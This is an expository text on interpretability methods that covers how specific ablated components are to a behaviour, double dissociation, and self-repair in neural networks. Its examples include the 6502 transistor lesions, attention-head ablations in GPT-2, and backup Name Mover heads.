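The simplest measure of how specific the components *S* are to behaviour A is *E*_A(*S*) − *E*_B(*S*), where *E*_A(*S*) is the average effect on A of ablating *S*, and *E*_B(*S*) is the average effect on a control behaviour B. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent both on addition and on completing names. Ablating head P lowers both scores by 60 points, while ablating head Q lowers the addition score by 30 points and the names score by 5. Head P matters more to addition, but head Q is more specific to it,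 because the difference is 25 for Q and 0 for P.

Head Q's 25 points could still arise because addition is easy to disrupt. If removing a random head lowers addition by 26 points and names by 3, the difference for a random head is already 23, and only 2 points of head Q's apparent specificity remain. Subtracting the difference for a matched control *C* corrects for this:

$$\big[E_A(S)-E_B(S)\big]-\big[E_A(C)-E_B(C)\big].$$

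Comparing *S* with *C* on addition alone would not be enough, because head P would pass that test even more easily than head Q. A test of specificity therefore needs at least two sets of components and two behaviours. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* compared four suspected heads with four control heads on both a test task and ordinary text. The two sets differed greatly in their effect on the task but little in their effect on the text.

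The scale also matters when the two behaviours start from different levels. A fall from 90 to 45 per cent is much larger in percentage points than a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, but both halve the accuracy.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a well-known warning about specificity. Jonas and Kording applied neuroscientists' usual methods to a processor that engineers understand completely, to see whether the methods would reveal what was already known about it. They chose the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Atari games console used a nearly identical processor. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its transistors.

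In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as three behaviours of a processor. They damaged one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently switched on. They then started each game and checked whether the processor drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
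|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

About 80 per cent of the transistors that mattered to any game mattered to every game. If Jonas and Kording had tested only Donkey Kong, they would have found at least 1,560 transistors necessary for it, but could not have told which of them were necessary for every game. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

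Jonas and Kording argued that the 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game are not specific to that game, because transistors implement simple functions such as adding binary digits. The usual reasoning would suggest that "perhaps there is a Donkey Kong transistor or a Space Invaders transistor", a finding they called "grossly misleading".

A claim that a component serves one behaviour in particular covers only the behaviours that researchers have compared. Suppose that three games run on the same processor and all add numbers before the first frame, but only Donkey Kong also subtracts. Breaking a transistor in the adder stops every game, while breaking one that only subtraction needs stops Donkey Kong alone. So only Donkey Kong seems to need that transistor, but a fourth game that subtracts would fail without it too. Jonas and Kording likewise expected that their findings would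 not carry over to other games.

Jonas and Kording thought that their experiment could have been more meaningful if they had isolated one function, for instance by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. A program that only added would have shown which transistors addition needs. They wrote that knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have searched for one. Neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain. Researchers who study language models can isolate a function more easily, since they can write thousands of sentences that differ only in which name occurs twice. But completing even the simplest of these sentences requires a good deal of general language processing.

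The comparison with trained networks has limits. Engineers designed the 6502 to run any program, whereas training adjusts a network's parts to the tasks in its training data and may produce parts that serve only one task. The lesions were also harsher than deletion, because a transistor that is always on sends false signals to the rest of the chip, much as a bad replacement value does in a network.

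### Selective units and important units

Researchers also look for specialised parts by recording what each part responds to. A unit is selective if it responds more strongly to one kind of input than to others. Jonas and Kording also tried this, comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel drawn most recently. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. Jonas and Kording examined five of these and found that none had a direct role in producing the brightness. Their tuning probably reflected differences between stages of the game.

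In 2018 two studies of image classifiers compared the selectivity of units with the effects of removing them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. One that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds only to dogs scores 1. They found that this index was a poor predictor of how much a unit's removal harmed the network's performance.

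Zhou, Sun and colleagues confirmed this in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, and also measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing a single unit hardly changed overall accuracy but could considerably reduce accuracy on particular classes, and the unit's selectivity predicted these reductions well.

The two results are compatible. If a classifier has 100 equally common classes, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on dogs by 30 percentage points without affecting the other classes, overall accuracy falls by only 0.3 points. The unit looks unimportant in the overall average because it affects only one class.

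### Five heads and their controls

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Juli Huang checked a head ablation in GPT-2 small at every step from the code to the conclusion. In the target task, copying, the model received four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang used 100 of these sequences to select heads and another 100 to test them. The control task was adding two numbers between 1 and 20.

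The first problem was the programming error mentioned earlier, which Huang found in existing code. The code zeroed a slice of an attention layer's output only after the output matrix had mixed the heads. Suppose two heads produce 1 and 2, and the matrix returns their sum and difference, (3, −1). Removing head 1 should give (2, −2), and removing head 2 should give (1, 1). Zeroing the first output gives (0, −1), which matches neither result.

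Huang measured the effect of each of the 144 heads with the faulty code and again with a correct version, which zeroes a head's result before the matrix mixes it with the others. The correlation between the two sets of effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the top-five lists again had no head in common.

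Accuracy was also a poor measure for these tasks, so Huang measured log-probability instead. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying problems right and none of the additions. An ablation cannot lower a score of zero, so accuracy would have shown no damage to addition whatever Huang removed, and every head that harmed copying would have looked specific to copying. When accuracy is near 100 per cent, it can also miss smaller effects. If the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.5, it is still the most probable word and accuracy stays the same, but the natural logarithm of its probability falls by 0.59.

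With the correct code and this measure, the five heads that mattered most for copying in the first half of the data had an average effect of 0.412 in the second half, which means that removing one of them cut the probability of the right word by about a third. Huang compared this average with two matched controls, each of 1,000 random draws of five heads.

| Heads removed, one at a time | Average effect on copying | Range |
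|---|---|---|
| The five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 |
| Five heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

The range for the selected heads is a 95 per cent confidence interval, and the range for the controls covers the middle 90 per cent of draws. None of the random draws matched the selected heads. Because Huang chose the heads on one half of the data and tested them on the other, luck in the selection cannot explain the difference. The control from the same layers also rules out the possibility that any head in those layers would have had the same effect.

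The selected heads were much less distinctive when Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, which implies that about two thirds of the effect on copying also appeared on addition. For random heads the average difference was 0.011, but it varied so much that about 8 per cent of the draws had a difference at least as large as that of the selected heads. In a larger run with 500 examples, planned in advance, the selected heads' difference shrank to 0.056 and about 27 per cent of random draws matched it. The five heads reliably matter more for copying than other heads do, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter more for copying than for addition.

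The result was clearer in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 and no random draw produced one as large. Huang's negative result for GPT-2 small therefore does not hold for attention heads in general.

The conclusion also depends on a weak control task. The model cannot add, so a lower log-probability for the right sum doesn't mean that an ability to add has suffered. It may reflect a general disturbance in how the model predicts numbers. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, whose output is available to every later layer, so one would expect removing them to cause such a disturbance. Huang also used only zero ablation. If other tasks depend on the constant part of these heads' outputs, mean ablation might make the same heads look more specific.

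### Circuits for six tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tested how specific whole circuits are. They used five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions.

Li and Subramani found the circuits with two attribution methods, which estimate the effect of patching each component without patching them one at a time. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) multiplies the change in a component's activation between a normal and an altered input by an average gradient. RelP (relevance patching) replaces that gradient with a signal calculated by different rules. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the 10 per cent of components with the highest scores.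 The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples.

They defined the specificity gap by comparing the damage that different circuits do to the same task. If Δ_A^B is the number of points that accuracy on task A falls when they ablate the circuit for task B, the gap for task A is

$$\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B .$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 50 points, and removing one of the other five circuits lowers it by 47 points on average, the gap is 3 points. They also measured reuse, the average share of an example's own components that belong to the task's circuit. If 16 of an example's 20 selected components are in the circuit, its reuse is 80 per cent.

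| Units | Attribution method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks therefore recurs across a task's examples, but removing it harms that task hardly more than removing another task's circuit does. Yet in a test of necessity, on every task except Boolean logic, removing the circuit clearly did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same number and type. Such a matched control shows that the selected components matter, but they may matter equally for all six tasks.

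The gaps are small because the circuits overlap. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. Circuits that the two attribution methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

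Some of this overlap follows from the small number of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit containing a tenth of these 234 components has about 23. In the Gemma models, MLP blocks made up more than 90 per cent of an EAP-IG circuit. If two circuits each contain 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. Only four blocks would remain outside each circuit, which would also make a matched control hard to construct.

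In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks and three of them heads. One head attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and the other two attended to whatever words the task required. Addition was a partial exception to the general pattern. When Li and Subramani removed only the components in the addition circuit that were not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95 per cent on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

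The small gaps do not seem to come from zero ablation. With mean ablation, they rose only from 0.7 to 1.6 points for EAP-IG and from 5.4 to 6.9 for RelP.

Earlier researchers sometimes took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. One study, for example, found that 78 per cent of the heads in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 Medium also served a task about coloured objects. Li and Subramani reply that components also overlap between addition and science questions, which have no obvious algorithm in common. They allow that reuse may be a real feature of how models work and might help them handle new tasks. Alternatively, an MLP block may use different neurons for different tasks, which a test on whole blocks cannot detect.

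The circuits of neurons fit this second explanation, but they describe each task poorly. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, so the selection for one example contains about 23,000 to 35,000 of them. At 4 per cent reuse, only about 900 to 1,400 of those belong to the task's circuit. The neuron circuit for IOI was also an exception, because removing it left accuracy on IOI unchanged. The circuit therefore wasn't necessary for IOI and couldn't be specific to it.

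A single task's specificity gap can be large even when its circuit isn't specific to that task, because the circuit may do more damage to every task than the other circuits do. Averaging the gaps over all the tasks removes this error if each circuit adds a fixed amount of general damage, because every circuit then counts equally as a task's own circuit and as another task's circuit. The averages in the table are therefore more reliable evidence than the individual gaps.

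### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists compare two behaviours and two lesions directly by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first behaviour and largely spares the second, while another lesion does the opposite. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the example of two patients with reading disorders. One could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones, while the other could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete ones.

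The opposite pattern in the second patient matters because one behaviour may be more fragile than another. Even two patients with opposite strengths don't always show that two tasks depend on different components. Suppose that a mildly injured patient scores 90 on task 1 and 60 on task 2, and a severely injured one scores 20 and 40. Each patient is better at a different task, but the mildly injured one outscores the other on both. Both tasks could depend on one shared resource, with performance on task 1 falling more sharply once little of it is left.

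A stronger pattern rules out this explanation. For two ablated sets *S*₁ and *S*₂, it requires

$$E_A(S_1)>E_A(S_2)\quad\text{and}\quad E_B(S_2)>E_B(S_1).$$

If all damage only reduced a single resource, and losing more of it never helped either behaviour, the first inequality would mean that removing *S*₁ destroyed more of the resource than removing *S*₂ did. Removing *S*₁ would then harm B at least as much as removing *S*₂, which contradicts the second inequality. The two patients with reading disorders meet this stronger condition.

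Many psychologists went further and inferred that each behaviour has its own module, a separate part of the system dedicated to it. *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) tested this inference on a connectionist network with no separable components. Plaut and Shallice had described the network in *Deep dyslexia* (1993). It maps the letters of a word to its meaning, then the meaning to its pronunciation, and a group of "clean-up" units helps it settle on the right meaning. Plaut and Shallice trained it on 40 words and gave concrete words more features of meaning than abstract ones.

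Cutting connections between the letters and the next layer mainly impaired the network's reading of abstract words, while cutting connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words. Both routes help to read both kinds of word, but concrete words rely more on the clean-up units because their meanings are richer, and abstract words rely more on the direct connections.

A small invented network shows that two shared parts can produce a perfect double dissociation. The network reads a word correctly if the total support for the right answer is more than 2.

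| Word | Support from part 1 | Support from part 2 | Without part 1 | Without part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.0, wrong | 2.5, right |
| Concrete | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5, right | 1.5, wrong |

Concluding that part 1 handles abstract words and part 2 handles concrete ones would overlook that each part also contributes to the other kind of word, one by 1.0 and the other by 1.5. The double dissociation shows only that the two parts contribute to the two behaviours in different proportions.

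Bullinaria accepts Plaut's results but disputes whether they count as a double dissociation without modules. He thinks the disagreement is mainly about the word "module", since the two damaged places clearly contribute different amounts to processing the two kinds of word. In his experiments with Chater, damage to networks that spread processing over many units produced only single dissociations, in which regular items survived better than irregular ones.

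Some earlier demonstrations of double dissociation used networks so small that single neurons acted as modules. Bullinaria checks for this by dividing one neuron's contribution to an output by the total of all contributions. In a network with 100 hidden units, few of these ratios were above 1. With 30 hidden units, many were much larger than 1, so losing one neuron could change the answer in either direction. He recommends using tens or even hundreds of times more hidden units than the task needs.

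But Bullinaria also reports a case in which a fully distributed network can produce a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones. How quickly performance on each kind of item declines depends on the type of damage, such as removing units or connections. The argument from a single resource doesn't apply here, because the two types of damage differ in more than amount. Chater concludes that a double dissociation is not a general test for modules, although data from brain damage can still rule out particular models.

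Plaut was also concerned about studies of single patients, because lesions of the same size had different effects in his network. An unusual patient may therefore reveal more about one injury than about how the system is organised. A similar problem arises if a researcher removes many random sets of heads from a language model and reports the two with the clearest opposite effects. Unlike a neurologist, the researcher can guard against this by testing the chosen sets on new examples and comparing them with all the random sets, as Huang did.

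A double dissociation can also fail to appear because the researcher removed the wrong kind of unit. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks that had learned 11 simple cognitive tasks. Recurrent networks process an input step by step and carry an internal state from one step to the next. They compared two tasks with no computational requirements in common. One was to respond in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other was to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

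In networks that used the softplus activation function, 74 per cent of the units were mainly active on one of the two tasks. Removing each group of specialised units produced a clear double dissociation, with an index of 0.59, where 0 means no separation. In networks that used tanh, only 30 per cent of the units were specialised. Removing them gave an index of 0.00, because the damage to the other task outweighed the selective effect, even though the units had been selected for responding mainly to one task.

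Saha and colleagues then searched the tanh networks for groups of directions in activation space. Removing these groups raised the index to 0.37 when the directions had to be at right angles and to 0.47 when they did not. The two tasks were therefore partly separable, although no division of the units had separated them well. The paper reports similar separations of content from style in vision models and of grammar from meaning in language models. It tested those by finding similar images or sentences rather than by ablation, so only the recurrent networks provide evidence about what happens to one task when the directions for another are removed.

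## Redundant parts and self-repair

Removing the three Name Mover heads from GPT-2 small barely weakens its preference for the right name, although they are among the heads that contribute most to it. The rest of a network can make up for a missing part in three ways: another part may already have been doing the same work, an idle part may become active after the removal, or a part that counteracted the removed one may now have less to counteract.

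Three hypothetical cases illustrate the difference. In the first, heads A and B send the same signal, and a later head adds 2 to the logit difference if it receives the signal from either. Removing A leaves the logit difference unchanged, and the other two heads behave as before. In the second, A itself adds 2, and B is a backup that adds nothing while A is working and 1.5 once A is gone. Removing A then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5. In the third, A adds 2 and a later head subtracts half of whatever A adds. Together they add 1, so removing A lowers the logit difference by 1 instead of 2.

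A researcher can tell these cases apart by recording the other heads with and without A. A parallel head's output stays the same, a backup's output grows, and an opposing head's output shrinks towards zero. Researchers call it self-repair when later components change what they do within the same run, as the backup and opposing heads do. The parallel case is the OR gate described earlier, or in Mill's terms a plurality of causes present at the same time.

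### The backup heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads when they investigated why removing the Name Movers hurt the model's performance so little. They remeasured the direct contributions of the remaining heads after the removal and identified eight that now helped to supply the name.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this change in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They set the Name Movers' outputs to zero on sentences from a single template, and the logit difference fell by 11 per cent, from 2.57 to 2.29. It fell by only 5 per cent in Wang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they used different sentences and a different replacement value. Although the loss was small, the heads' contributions changed a great deal.

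| Direct contribution to the logit difference | Intact | Name Movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight Backup Name Movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |

Gong and colleagues emphasise that the backups' contribution roughly tripled. But the other 133 heads, which include the two Negative Name Movers, gained about as much, going from net opposition to net support. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that earlier work by McDougall and colleagues attributed part of the backup behaviour to heads that suppress a word the model is already about to predict. These heads suppress the word less when earlier heads no longer promote it.

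Even in the intact model, the backup heads direct 19 per cent of their attention to the correct name on average, compared with 3 per cent for other heads. Head 10.6, for example, gives "Mary" 29 per cent of its attention but adds only 0.07 to the logit difference. It adds 0.21 when the Name Movers are removed.

Removing both groups together does far more damage than the separate effects would suggest.

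| Heads removed | Sum of the effects of removing each head alone | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight Backup Name Movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found that self-repair also occurs when a larger model recalls facts. They studied a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They compared two measures of each layer's importance to the logit of the most probable next token.

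The direct effect, *D*, is how much the logit would fall if the layer's own contribution disappeared while every other component kept its original output. Because outputs add up in the residual stream, a researcher can calculate *D* from the intact run, provided that the final normalisation stays fixed. The total effect, *T*, is how much the logit falls in an ordinary ablation, where later components respond to the change. The difference

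$$R = D - T$$

is the amount that the later components restore. With the invented dormant backup, *D* is 2 and *T* is 0.5, so *R* is 1.5. *R* can also be negative, as in the first section's example, where removing head A cost 1.5 directly and 2.5 in total.

McGrath and colleagues expected *T* to be at least as large as *D*, since removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But the direct effect was larger for most layers and prompts. To find out why, they removed one layer at a time and recalculated the direct effects of all later layers. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, layer 20 contributed substantially more, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster whose heads grow back.

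Much of the repair came from MLP blocks instead. Many late blocks had been lowering the logit of the most probable token, and they lowered it less when an attention layer that raised it was removed. Changes in later attention layers contributed more to the response when McGrath and colleagues removed early layers, but when they removed layer 23 of 32, almost all of the response came from MLP blocks lowering the logit less. That layer's direct effect on a prompt accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the response.

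In the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Because this repair was incomplete on average, ablation still gave some indication of which layers mattered. But a ranking by total effect could put a layer that contributed more below one that contributed less, if the loss of the first was largely repaired and the loss of the second was not repaired at all.

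Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so self-repair does not require dropout, though dropout may still encourage it in models such as GPT-2. They conjecture that training itself sometimes breaks components, which would favour networks that can work without them, but they did not test this.

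### How much comes back, and by what means

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing one attention head at a time from models in several families. For most of the models they used a million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of training texts, and replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They calculated *R* for the logit of the correct next token. Since a head usually matters on only a few tokens, they focused on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest.

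Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but on average it restored only part of their original effect. The amount restored varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. It ranged from almost nothing to more than the ablation had removed, in which case the model predicted the token better without the head.

Part of the repair comes from layer normalisation and requires no response from any later head or neuron. A head with a large direct effect often points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. This lowers the scale by which the final normalisation divides the stream from *S* to *S*′. If the original logit is ℓ and the replacement value contributes nothing to it, the new logit is

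$$\ell' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(\ell - D).$$

If ℓ is 10, *D* is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the new logit is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2 per cent change in scale restores 38 per cent of the head's contribution because it enlarges the whole remaining logit.

Rushing and Nanda could isolate this mechanism in Pythia-160M because its attention heads and MLP blocks run in parallel within each layer, so only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer. Ablating one such head lowered the normalisation scale on 91 per cent of the selected tokens with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been increasing it before the ablation.

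Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to avoid extreme values. They conclude that some apparent self-repair may be a by-product of putting a model into a state that no input would produce. To reduce this effect, they recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalisation scale fixed.

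Rushing and Nanda also traced the weaker opposition of MLP blocks to individual neurons. The last MLP block in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, yet in over 40 per cent of cases a single neuron made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect. The neurons involved differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens examined.

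Selecting the neurons with the most repair after measuring them makes the mechanism look simpler than it is. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 40 per cent of the neurons in the last block changed their contributions by small amounts that largely cancelled out. The repair by the few strongest neurons can therefore add up to more than the repair by the whole block.

Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation for backup heads, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer improves the model's current prediction, and that a head performs a task if the residual stream indicates that the task still needs doing. Removing the head that usually performs the task does not remove that indication, so a later head takes over. Rushing and Nanda support this with an experiment in which they replaced the backup heads' input with the residual stream that the Name Movers read,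 and the backups began to move names. The backups also sometimes moved names on ordinary text with nothing removed, so whether a head acts as a backup may depend on the sentence rather than on the head. However, induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, did not seem to be repaired, and this counts against the hypothesis.

### Conditional co-ablation

A search that removes one head at a time from the intact model can miss a dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a backup and an irrelevant head can even have the same activation, the same effect when removed alone, and the same effect on the output when their activations change very slightly. Their proof uses a network with the output

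$$y = q + (1-q)\,b,$$

where *q* is 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and *b* is the backup's activation. An irrelevant head has activation *n*, which does not appear in the formula. In the intact network, *q*, *b* and *n* are all 1.

While *q* is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of *b*, so removing either the backup or the irrelevant head, or slightly changing either activation, has no effect on the output. Any score calculated only from these results must be the same for both heads. Removing the primary heads sets *q* to 0, which makes the output equal to *b*. Removing the backup as well then lowers the output from 1 to 0, while removing the irrelevant head still has no effect.

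Conditional co-ablation uses this difference. A researcher chooses a primary set *S* and measures every other head's ablation effect twice, once with *S* present and once with *S* removed. The score for head *u* is the growth in the size of its effect:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\mathcal{E}(u\mid S\text{ present}).$$

To calculate the size 𝓔, Gong and colleagues take the change in every token's logit and compute the variance of these changes, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. They then average over sentences. A change that raises all logits equally has a size of zero, because it leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Subtracting the effect in the intact model prevents heads that were important all along from dominating the ranking. (The change in a head's effect also equals the sum of all its interaction terms with the removed heads,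 which the next section explains.)

Gong and colleagues removed the three Name Movers and ranked the remaining 141 heads on 96 sentences, repeating this with four random samples. They scored the rankings by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

| Ranking score | State of the model | ROC-AUC for the eight backups |
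|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head | Intact | 0.603 |
| Best of the attribution scores | Intact | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head | Name Movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in that effect | Both | 0.941 |
| Activity correlated with the Name Movers' activity | Intact | 0.93 |

The last row limits what we can conclude from comparing 0.941 with 0.665. The intact model contains evidence about which heads are backups, because backups tend to be active when the Name Movers are. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only scores computed for each head separately. But correlated activity cannot show that one head would take over from another.

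Only eight of the 141 heads were known backups, so even a ROC-AUC of 0.941 leaves many errors near the top of the ranking. Four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, as were about six of the top 20. Some of the other high-ranked heads may also help with the repair, because Wang and colleagues' list of backups may be incomplete.

Removing any important heads might have exposed the same backups. To check this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most like the Name Movers in their depth in the network, the damage caused by removing them, and the size of the resulting change in the model's output. On two new samples of sentences, the 16 best matches had average ROC-AUCs of 0.397 and 0.405, while the Name Movers scored 0.944 and 0.934. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much their removal disturbs the model.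 Removing four unrelated heads along with the Name Movers lowered the ROC-AUC to 0.74.

Another concern is circularity, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by removing the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact model alone. They looked for heads that attended to the right name and could copy it, then separated those with a large direct contribution from those with a small one. The three strongest were the Name Movers. Of the five weak heads they kept, three were known backups. Ranking heads by growth identified these five with a ROC-AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for removing one head at a time. Normalisation did not explain the results either. When its statistics were held fixed, the known backups kept about 80 per cent of their growth and the original ranking improved.

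To test whether the backups carry out the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the Name Movers and kept the outputs of other heads fixed at their values from the intact run, so that these heads could not respond to the removal.

| Heads held at their intact outputs | Further fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Eight known backups | 0.57 |
| Eight heads with the highest growth | 0.90 |
| Eight heads with the best attribution score on the intact model | 1.36 |
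| Eight random heads | 0.27 |

The known backups contribute to the repair, because the total loss would be 0.85 instead of 0.28 if they could not respond. But none of them are among the eight heads with the best attribution scores, and preventing those eight from responding did more than twice as much damage as preventing the known backups from responding. This agrees with the earlier finding that about half of the recovered contribution came from heads outside the backup group.

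Removing the Name Movers and the highest-growth heads also did not closely reproduce the effect of removing the Name Movers and the known backups. The logit differences in the two experiments differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 when random heads were removed instead of the highest-growth ones.

The evidence is weaker on other tasks and models. Gong and colleagues compared each head's growth with the repair it did, measured by holding only that head at its intact output. The rank correlation was positive in 11 of 12 tests but averaged only 0.12. They also removed four induction heads and ten further heads from each of eight other models. Removing the ten heads with the highest growth always did more damage than removing ten random heads. Averaged over model families, it did 6.70 times as much damage, but choosing the ten heads by a gradient-based score from the intact model gave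 a ratio of 6.86. The large advantage on the IOI task therefore did not carry over to induction.

### Removing redundant groups

Induction heads are another example of how much a small set can leave out. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* groups the heads of GPT-2 small by how closely the directions one head writes match those another reads. One group of 30 heads contains all five of the model's known induction heads. The paper measures "induction gain" by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and subtracting the model's average loss on the copy from its average loss on the original. Because the tokens are random, the model can do better on the copy only by using the earlier text.

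Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads with their averages reduced this gain by 60.8 per cent. Doing the same to all 30 heads reduced it by 94.7 per cent, compared with a median of 1.9 per cent for control groups with the same number of heads in each layer. If the other 25 heads had acted only through the five induction heads, replacing their outputs too would have made no further difference. Some of them must therefore support copying by another route. The experiment doesn't show whether they do so in the intact model or only after the induction heads are removed. Recording their contributions before and after removing the five would help to decide this.

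When removing parts of a network has little effect, researchers can mistake irrelevant parts for redundant ones. Two studies of Geneformer, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells, raise this problem in different ways.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, ranked the 324 attention heads of a single-cell foundation model by how well their attention weights matched known regulatory links between genes. He then tested how well the model's attention predicted which genes change activity when another gene is suppressed. The intact model scored 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the 50 highest-ranked heads did not change the score significantly (0.701), but removing 20 random heads lowered it significantly, to 0.697.

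Kendiukhov describes this as distributed redundancy, but the same result would occur if the highest-ranked heads had nothing to do with the prediction. Although removing them did change the model's internal state, so the ablation had an effect, this does not show that they contribute to this task. Evidence of redundancy would require a larger set whose removal destroys the prediction, even though removing each part separately does little.

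In a second study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed features from layer 5 of Geneformer. These features are directions in activation space that a separate network, a sparse autoencoder, had learned to pick out. He removed them in groups of three, most of them related to the same biological process, and measured the effect on features in layer 17. The effect of removing two features together averaged 0.74 times the sum of their separate effects, and the effect of removing three averaged 0.59 times the sum. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 4,703 were smaller than the sum and only seven were larger.

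Kendiukhov interprets these ratios as redundancy that deepens with the number of features. In the IOI circuit, however, redundancy produced a ratio of 1.9, because each group could partly replace the other until both were removed. Removing both parts of an OR gate or an AND gate lowers the output by 1. The separate effects add up to 0 in the OR gate, so the joint effect is larger than their sum, but they add up to 2 in the AND gate, which gives a ratio of 0.5. We would therefore expect a ratio below 1 when both parts are necessary. Such a ratio can also occur when several features influence a later one whose response has a limit. The Geneformer ratios show that the effects overlap, but not that one feature can compensate for the loss of another.

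### Is a dormant backup a cause?

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that produces an output in the intact network is responsible for it, or the components that would compensate if that layer were lost. One answer is that a dormant backup is not a cause, because it contributes nothing to the output on that occasion. The backup resembles the other gang members in Mackie's example, who would have committed the crime if Smith and Jones had not.

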